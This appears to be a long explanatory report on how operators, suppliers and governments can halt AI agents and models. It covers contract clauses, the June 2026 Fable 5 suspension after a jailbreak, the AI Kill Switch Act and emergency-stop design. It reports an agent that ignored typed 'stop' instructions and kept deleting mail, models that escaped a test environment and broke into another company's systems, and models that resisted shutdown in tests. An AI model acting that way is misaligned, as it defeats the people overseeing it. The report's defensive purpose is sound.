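| Anywhere, with published weights | The whole system | Nothing in copies already downloaded | Existing copies keep running |

Published weights protect an operator if the supplier suddenly withdraws the model, but they also leave the operator as the only party able to halt the system, so no supplier will cut off the model if the operator's staff miss a problem. That could change if governments moved the control into hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorization.

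Wherever the model runs, the operator should have a way to stop its agents without the supplier's help. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool for this called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs. An operator can get part of this control by giving each agent separate credentials, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. If the agent that pays bills and the one that answers customers share a key, revoking it stops both.

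### What suppliers require in high-stakes uses

A supplier's terms can impose an override duty before a statute does. The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already requires human control over many of the same uses. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy binds Anthropic's direct customers and businesses that reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller.

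Anthropic's policy covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must meaningfully review it before a business acts on it or passes it on as advice. The business must also tell the individual that it used AI. The previous rule, from Anthropic's 2025 update, applied only to outputs that reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A company that uses Claude to rank its own job applicants now needs a reviewer for those rankings.

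The invoice agent is probably outside the policy's high-risk rules, which exclude business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. If the company also asks the agent to rate its accounts clerks, the rules apply to the ratings. The rules make an exception for some wholly favourable decisions. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without a reviewer where the law permits, but a reduced payment needs a reviewer.

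Stricter rules apply when physical equipment acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for instance by moving through a space where people walk. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force, temperature and the like must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model, so that a mistaken or manipulated output can't exceed them.

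If Claude steers a robotic forklift in a warehouse, the forklift has to halt safely when the internet connection fails. The same mechanism should work if Anthropic withdraws the model, since both events affect the forklift in much the same way. An operator that has met this requirement has already done some of the preparation for an ordered shutdown. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't mention a lost connection.

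Anthropic enforces the policy itself. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the operator or slow, suspend or end the operator's access. An operator that gives nobody the power to stop its system therefore risks the supplier stopping it at a time the operator didn't choose.

### When a supplier may cut an operator off

Suppliers reserve wide rights to suspend service. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* quotes Anthropic's commercial terms as they stood in May 2026. Anthropic could suspend a customer if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services or that the customer was breaking certain rules. It could also suspend service if the law prohibited the service or would make it materially more expensive to provide, or if one of Anthropic's own vendors cut off something the service needed. Anthropic accepted no liability for the consequences, including lost data and profits.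 ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

OpenAI's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow suspension for a breach of the terms, to comply with the law, or where OpenAI decides in its sole discretion that suspension is necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI promises only to try to give advance notice. Under the services agreement that OpenAI used in mid-2025, if an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI had to notify the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' written notice. This helps a business if its model gradually becomes less suitable, but does not protect it against a sudden loss of access.

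A supplier may also suspend a customer by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts. The company complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later restored the accounts and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Most operators are probably more likely to face a mistaken suspension than a government order. A suspension is also harder to handle in one respect, because the operator loses every model from that supplier at once.

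### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The US Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, and the order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables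 Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's older models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, then its most capable alternative.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its tests, older and less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Operators lost access to the models although they had no part in the dispute.

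The State of AI reported that sessions already running failed and new requests went to a weaker model. The rerouting could also cause problems, because a business might keep accepting the agent's work without noticing that the model had changed.

Security teams lost a tool they had been using to find flaws in their own software. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the customers affected abroad included many of Europe's largest companies. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a British MP who wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

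Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion claims in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It sued the government rather than Anthropic. If its contract contained the suspension clause that ConductAtlas quotes, that clause would have made a claim against Anthropic difficult.

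Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, an advisory note for technology executives, judged that the immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. That is probably right for the typical customer, since few businesses can rebuild a payment process around a new model that quickly. The same order a year later would have done much more damage.

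The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals generally. The essay also questions whether a person who gets a reply to a prompt has received an export, since that person never sees the model's weights or code. US regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible on its face but agrees it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. Operators with urgent work could not wait for a court to decide.

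Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect security risks proactively and report malicious activity.

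Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The filter blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. An operator that simply reconnected its coding agent on July 1 would have been running a system it had not tested.

### What to put in the contract

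No contract clause could have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a contract can't authorize a supplier to disobey a government order. A good contract can still specify who must notify whom, how quickly, and what the operator can take with it when access ends.

| Clause | What the operator should ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop access | Power for named staff to halt a task, an agent or the whole account without the supplier's approval | Waiting for a support desk takes too long while payments are going out |
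| Notice | Immediate warning to a phone or mailbox that someone watches, giving the models affected, the reason and the likely duration; longer notice where the law allows | The June order took effect on a Friday evening |
| Response time | A named person who must answer an urgent request within a fixed time, both to stop a system and to appeal a suspension | The company suspended in April had only a form |
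| Logs | Access to records during a suspension, and the right to export them | Staff have to know which tasks the agent finished |
| Fallback | No automatic switch to another model without the operator's consent; a list of acceptable substitutes; a refund and a right to leave if the loss continues | A weaker model may make mistakes that nobody is checking for |

In the EU, an operator of a high-risk system will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months under Article 26 of the AI Act. The supplier may keep its copy for less time. Anthropic, for example, made 30 days' retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, so that it could investigate jailbreaks. An operator reviewing its log clause therefore shouldn't assume that the supplier's copy will still exist when an authority asks for it.

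A small business that accepts standard terms online will not get most of these clauses. It can still copy the agent's records to its own storage every day, hold an account with a second supplier, and set its software to halt when the expected model is unavailable. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, advises customers to find out what remedies they have when they lose access for reasons outside their control. In many cases they will have none, which is useful to know before deciding how much work to give the agent.

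### Planning for the loss of a model

Gartner advises ranking every affected process by how critical and autonomous it is, how reversible its results are and how much it depends on one model. Each operator then decides which processes can move to another model. Gartner also warns against relying on the supplier's automatic fallback, because a substitute may differ in quality, tool use and safety behaviour.

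The invoice company can probably move invoice reading and entry drafting to a weaker model, since a clerk checks the drafts. Releasing irrevocable instant payments should stop until somebody has tested the substitute model. If no available model is good enough for a task, the work goes back to people.

The choice of backup depends on the kind of shutdown. In June, an operator could have switched to Opus 4.8, because the order covered only two models, but that would not have helped the company that lost all its accounts in April. A model from a second American supplier would have worked in both cases, though not under a wider US order. An operator outside the United States that can't tolerate any interruption might keep a model with published weights on its own machines, even if it is less capable. That would be an expensive precaution for a business that could process its bills by hand for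 three weeks.

An operator may also need to know who uses its system. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks might let a supplier cut off fewer users when complying with a similar order. They would have helped Legion little, because the order excluded some of its own developers.

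A model can also become unavailable without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that had planned a product around that model's general release would have needed a fallback before it had started.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

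On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a duty on developers of the most powerful AI systems, but the bill's text is broader.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered entity" as one that operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one, and makes that technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The entity and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The technology is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market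 prices.

A firm can meet all three without having trained a model. A travel company whose customers book through an assistant built on Claude would seem to be covered if the assistant brought in $500 million a year. The bill doesn't specify whether that means the price of the holidays or only the company's commission. The company with the invoice agent would not be covered, whatever its size, if only its own staff used the agent. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so coverage could change.

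The Secretary would also have to make a rule requiring each covered entity to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output (the bill calls this stopping "inference");
2. end users' access;
3. suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the entity or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
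4. shut the technology down.

The travel company could meet these requirements for its own assistant by cutting its connection to Claude, but it could not shut down Claude itself. The bill's phrase "covered technology of such covered entity" may limit the duty to what the company runs, though the wording is open to dispute. A firm near the revenue threshold would want its supplier to promise help with each of the four requirements.

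When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of a risk. These are slowing the system or limiting access or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the Secretary only has to consider these things, a final rule could leave out the gentler measures. Oddly, the binding rule is due in 90 days, before the voluntary shutdown standards, which are due in 180.

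The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It also includes "loss of control", where a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The June jailbreak does not fit this definition well, because a person had got around the safeguards, no serious harm had followed, and the model had not pursued a goal of its own. Lieu's office cites the June shutdown as a reason for the bill, but the government might have struggled to issue the same order under the bill.

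A company that received an order would have to notify each operator and user, as soon and as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. It would not have to warn them before the shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days without a decision would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Only the company could use these routes, and the bill would give a customer in Legion's position no appeal and no compensation.

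Violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, which include the duty to notify operators. The bill exempts trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of finding them.

Another Moran bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for its own incident reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would not create a shutdown power.

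Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority require the relevant operator, in the EU's broad sense of the word, to correct, withdraw or recall a system within at most 15 working days if the authority finds that the system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules. If the operator fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. A business using a system under such an order would usually have days to arrange its fallback, whereas Anthropic's customers had hours at best.

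### Should a government have this power?

Supporters argue that companies may be unable or unwilling to stop their own systems in time. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in a statement published by Lieu's office that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning model. The sponsors also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

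The June shutdown is another argument because it showed that the government will act even without a law designed for the purpose. Rozenshtein thinks that if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic objected to the order but said it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process.

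Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that the bill would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use a kill switch quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He adds that American law would not bind Chinese developers and that a government switch over a communications technology could threaten free speech.

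His point about speed is strong against emergency orders, because the Secretary would have to consult two other officials and determine that an incident had occurred, and an intrusion may be over by then. It is weaker against the duty to maintain the four capabilities, because the company could use those itself within minutes. His worry about a false baseline is harder to assess. It depends on companies already competing to build better stops, but Staufer and colleagues found in their survey that some autonomous agents have no documented stop.

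Attackers might also target a mandatory switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that the mandate would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US encryption device designed to let the government read messages, and critics feared that others would exploit the same access. The analogy is partly sound, because anyone who stole control of a supplier's shutdown command could halt thousands of businesses at once. But hosted suppliers already have such a command, as events in June showed, so the added risk would come mainly from giving more people access to it or making companies build it in a standard way.

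The bill only partly answers Frazier and Klaassen's objection that lawmakers' plans for kill switches are unclear. It names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would use the switch, but the shutdown could range from one user's account to an entire model. It is also unclear when the Secretary could use the switch, because "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that breaks into another company's systems to one that ignores an instruction in some "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. An operator can't predict from this text whether an incident at another customer would cause it to lose its own model.

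Graduated measures could matter more to operators than the power to shut a model down. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticizes the lack of proportionate remedies between those two extremes. Anthropic eventually resolved the June dispute with a filter aimed at one behaviour. If the government could have ordered the company to block cybersecurity requests while it built that filter, businesses using Fable 5 to read invoices could probably have kept doing so.

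## Designing a stop that leaves the system safe

An operator that can halt its AI system without the supplier's help still has to decide what state a stop should leave it in. Cutting all power to a crane with a load in the air may be more dangerous than letting it finish the lift. If someone halts a bill-paying agent between sending a payment and recording it, a clerk may pay the same bill again. The design should therefore start by identifying the possible harms, including those a stop can cause.

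### Harms and safe states

The invoice agent might pay the wrong account, pay a bill twice, pay too much, or email a vendor's bank details to a stranger. Halting it may leave bills overdue. No single control prevents all of these harms. If the company removes the agent's permission to release funds, the bad payments end, but the agent can still read the mailbox and send messages, so it could still leak bank details.

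How fast a harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it help determine which control a company needs. A clerk can correct a misfiled invoice days later, but a run of wrong instant payments builds up quickly and can't be reversed, so the company needs a control that acts before anyone notices a problem.

The safe state follows from the list. For this agent, it could mean that no payments go out, drafts and incoming invoices stay where they are, and staff can see which payments the bank has already accepted. For a CV-screening system, it might be enough that no rejections go out. When a pharmacy's chatbot stops, a customer who has just asked about a dose should at least get a phone number.

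Physical equipment often needs power to stay safe. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, notes that brakes and magnetic chucks (which hold a workpiece in place) may have to keep working after the stop.

Some AI systems can't be stopped safely unless something else takes over. If an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, cutting the dose to zero is dangerous, and holding the last dose is safe only until the water changes. A person or a simpler controller has to take over dosing before the AI system stops. The operator of such a system should design this handover before designing the stop button.

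### Stop categories, on machines and in software

Machine builders already have three stop categories, defined in IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in what happens to the power supply of the machine's actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce movement). According to Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, a risk assessment determines which categories a machine needs. The current edition of the standard is the 2016 text with a 2021 amendment (IEC, 2026).

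| Category | On a machine | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | Cut the agent's access to its tools at once | May leave a transaction half-finished |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Finish or cancel the current step, then cut access | Relies on software that may be the source of the trouble |
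| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | Pause the agent, which keeps its access | Only the pause keeps the agent from acting |

To apply these categories, an operator has to identify the system's actuators. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents are the tools it acts through, such as its bank connection and email account. Turning off the server that runs the model is therefore not quite a category 0 stop, since payments the agent has already handed to another program may still go out. Blocking the agent's access to the bank comes closer, and works even if the model keeps producing text.

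Category 1 carries over less well. A press stops under control because engineers built a brake and a circuit for that purpose, whereas an agent that winds itself down uses much of the same software that may be failing. The usual remedy is a deadline. The agent gets, say, ten seconds to finish or cancel the current step, and then it loses its access whatever it is doing. (Operating systems have long stopped programs this way, with a request to exit followed by a forced exit.)

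Category 2 corresponds to the pause, which is a poor choice for an emergency because the agent keeps all its access. The summary of ISO 13850 lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

### What an emergency stop has to do

ISO 13850 assumes that the person using an emergency stop is frightened, in a hurry and possibly not an expert. That person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and in any operating mode. The stop must override all other functions without disabling other protection, such as fire suppression. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

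Many software controls would fail these tests. A full shutdown of Microsoft's Payables Agent, for instance, seems to take at least two actions. Killing an agent's process may stop it only briefly, because hosting software often restarts a program that has died. To keep the agent off, the operator has to change the setting that makes the hosting software restart it. If the company's fraud filter runs inside the same service as the agent, shutting down the service also removes the filter.

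Software designers often guard a dangerous button with a confirmation prompt ("Are you sure?"). The machinery standard instead prevents accidental presses through placement and protective shrouds, which delay an emergency stop less. A reasonable software equivalent would be a stop button that sits on its own part of the screen and must be held down for a second.

By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. ISO allows a stop to cover a narrower zone when stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or needlessly affect production, as long as people can tell which zone each button covers. An operator with several agents could likewise provide a labelled stop for each agent and one for all of them.

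The most demanding principle is that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the stop button. An employee who must first work out what will happen to forty half-sent payments will hesitate, and may be right to. The designer has to work out those consequences beforehand and make the button safe to press in nearly every case. This is hard for software that might be halfway through moving a customer database, and an operator that can't achieve it should list the unsafe cases next to the button.

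The standard also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. An operator that gives an agent unlimited authority to make payments and relies on a stop button is wrongly using the backup as its main safeguard. When payments are instant, the button can prevent only those that haven't been made yet.

### EU rules for autonomous machines

From January 20, 2027, new machines in the EU must meet the stop requirements in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. The EU corrected this date after publication, and some news items still give January 14. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, and dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under it. Manufacturers bear the design duties, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The Regulation excludes road vehicles, so it does not cover robotaxis.

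The general rules require a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and has priority over the start controls. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. If machines work together, the stop control must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For example, a robot arm's stop control might also have to halt the conveyor that feeds it.

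Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck, must have a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts from the machine and order it to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The control system must also perform its safety functions independently of the supervisor's orders, so that a mistaken order can't make the truck hit somebody.

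The supervisor may give these orders only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. This is sensible for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. Manufacturers can avoid this problem by making the machine stop automatically when the picture is lost.

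The Regulation already takes that approach to remote-controlled machines. They must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive within a set time. An operator can do the same in software by giving an agent permission to act for one minute at a time and having a monitoring program renew that permission. If the monitoring program crashes, the agent's permission runs out.

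For machines that learn, control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The Digital Omnibus moved more detailed AI requirements out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. They must include the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14 and its stop button, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

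*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards, says the change was contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves machinery without AI-specific obligations for two years. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but according to the article, standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

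The objection is fair about data quality and about people's ability to understand and override a system's decisions. It is weaker about stopping, because the Machinery Regulation's rules on stops and on learning machines will apply from January. In the article's example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and the driver uses the brake pedal just in time. A better stop control would not have helped much, since the danger was that the driver might rely on the automatic brake.

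### Stopping an AI agent step by step

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor Article 14 sets out how to halt a software agent, so the operator has to write its own sequence. For the invoice agent, it could look like this:

1. Halt new steps. A switch outside the model makes the surrounding program refuse every further action that the model requests. The program also stops opening tasks for new mail.
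2. Cancel queued work. Payments that the agent has already passed to a payment program will go out on schedule unless someone removes them there.
3. Stop any agents it started. An agent may have given part of the job to others, which can keep running after it has ended. The operator needs a record of which agent started which.
4. Revoke credentials. These are the keys, passwords and tokens that the agent uses to reach the bank, the mailbox and the accounts. Some tokens remain valid until they expire, even after an administrator has disabled the account, so the operator should find out how long that takes.
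5. Deal with half-finished transactions.
6. Keep the logs, in a place where the agent can't alter or delete them.

The order can change. If nobody understands what the agent is doing, it may be best to revoke its access to the bank first. But staff will then need their own credentials to cancel the queue, because the agent's will no longer work. Someone should also save the agent's working memory before killing its process, or the best evidence of what went wrong may disappear.

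Half-finished transactions need the most thought. If a payment has not reached the bank, staff can cancel it. If the bank has confirmed it, staff record it and, if it was wrong, ask for the money back. A payment that the agent sent without getting a reply is more difficult, because sending it again may pay the vendor twice and dropping it may leave the vendor unpaid. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the receiving system, if it supports such references, treats a second copy as the same instruction. Otherwise, someone has to ask the bank whether it received the payment.

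Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave harmful changes in place. Suppose a fraudulent email persuades the agent to change a vendor's bank details, and a clerk halts the agent before it pays. The false details are still in the company's records, and the next person to pay that vendor by hand will send the money to the fraudster. The stop procedure therefore has to undo, or at least flag, whatever the agent changed in its last few tasks.

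### Why a typed request is not a stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to help clear an email inbox. Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and talked to it through a messaging app. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting. Willison (2026), a software blog, reproduces Yue's account and describes screenshots in which the agent ran commands to put old mail in the trash.

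At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes Yue told the agent not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue couldn't halt it from a phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which Yue told the agent that it had stopped only after Yue killed all the processes on the machine.

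Yue thought the cause was "compaction", in which an agent shortens its record of a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait, according to Yue's explanation on Willison's blog.

The damage is less certain than the headlines suggest. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Both seem to be based on Yue's own posts, and mail in a trash folder is often recoverable. The screenshots are good evidence of the failure to stop, however many emails were lost.

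A typed "stop" is more text for the model to read. The surrounding program may hold the message until the current run of steps ends. Once the model gets the message, it has to interpret it alongside its earlier instructions and the emails it is working through, and it may then answer politely and continue. The screenshots don't show which of these happened to Yue, but it hardly matters for the design, because a real stop control would have worked in every case.

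The control has to act on the program, the credentials or the machine, and must work without the model's cooperation. One way to check a design is to ask whether the stop would still work if the model produced only random output. In tests, some models have resisted or worked around attempts to stop them, so an agent should not have permission to change its own stop control. An operator should check whether a "Stop" button inside a chat window cuts off the agent's access or only sends a message.

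### Who can reach the control

Yue had a working control, but it was in another room. The European Union's machinery rules require emergency stops to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. Where a machine has several control stations, the rules also require that using one lock out the others, except for the stop controls, so that only one station can run the machine but anyone at any station can stop it.

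Operators of software agents could divide permissions in the same way, so that many people can stop the agent and few can restart it. Microsoft's Payables Agent doesn't allow this, because anyone who can deactivate the agent can also reconfigure it. A company that doesn't want to give every weekend clerk that right could instead give the clerk a separate switch that blocks the agent's access to the bank.

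Access to the stop control should not depend on anything likely to fail at the same time as the agent. If the stop is available only through the company's login system, nobody can reach it during an outage of that system. The clerk should be able to use it from a phone at home, without first finding the one colleague who knows where the settings page is.

Giving more people access to the stop control makes misuse easier, since a disgruntled employee or an intruder could halt the agent maliciously. The risk is small for an invoice agent, because bills can usually wait a day. But a malicious stop of a system that balances an electricity grid could be as bad as the faults the control is meant to contain, so the operator may reasonably require two people to approve a stop or keep the control in a guarded room.

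### When no person is fast enough

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because it had no good way to stop its own software, an ordinary automated order router with no AI in the modern sense. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what went wrong, is still one of the most useful documents on stopping an automated system.

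The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Before August 1, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new orders accidentally activated. The function had once counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it now kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

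Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

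Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed the unconnected $2 million limit in under a second. No employee could have reacted that fast, but software could have, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must have "kill functionality". Article 12 of RTS 6, a set of technical rules for such firms, requires them to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately at every trading venue they are connected to. This corresponds to cancelling the queue in the agent sequence. Cancelling orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because its orders were turning into trades within moments and its router kept sending new ones. A firm also has to block new orders, and an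 automatic limit is the surest way to do so in time.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the invoice company. Suppose its agent develops a fault and makes 20 wrong payments a minute of €400 each. Seven minutes pass before it halts, and 60 payments already in the queue still go out. The amount exposed is:

€400 × (20 × 7 + 60) = €400 × 200 = €80,000

If an automatic limit halts the agent after a minute and a half and also cancels the queue, the exposure falls to:

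€400 × (20 × 1.5 + 0) = €400 × 30 = €12,000

| | Queue still goes out | Queue cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent halts after 7 minutes | €80,000 | €56,000 |
| Agent halts after 1.5 minutes | €36,000 | €12,000 |

These amounts are the money at risk, and the final loss will be smaller because some recipients will send the money back. Halting sooner reduces the exposure by €44,000 and cancelling the queue reduces it by €24,000, so the company needs both, but it should choose the faster halt if it can afford only one.

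The seven minutes might consist of three for someone to notice the problem, two to decide, one to find the control and one for the control to take effect. A faster stop command would then save at most €8,000, because it could shorten only the last minute. An automatic limit would remove nearly all of the six minutes before that.

The payments in this example are small. Coupa's agent averaged about $8,400 per payment, so the same 200 payments at that size would expose almost $1.7 million.

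### The cost of false stops

An automatic limit will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. A cap of 30 payments in any ten minutes would have stopped the faulty agent after a minute and a half. It would also stop a properly working agent on the last Friday of the month if the company pays all its vendors that day.

The limit is worth having for the invoice company because it saves €68,000 per real fault in the example. If a false stop costs €200 in staff time and late fees (an invented figure, but probably not far off for a small office), the saving from one real fault covers the cost of 340 false stops, or one a week for six and a half years.

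The calculation leaves out how people behave. After the tenth false alarm, a manager may raise the cap until it no longer triggers, or tell the clerk to release held payments without looking. The limit would then no longer protect the company in practice. It's better to base the cap on what is abnormal for that agent on that day, and to use signs other than volume, such as two payments for the same invoice or a payment to an account that changed this week.

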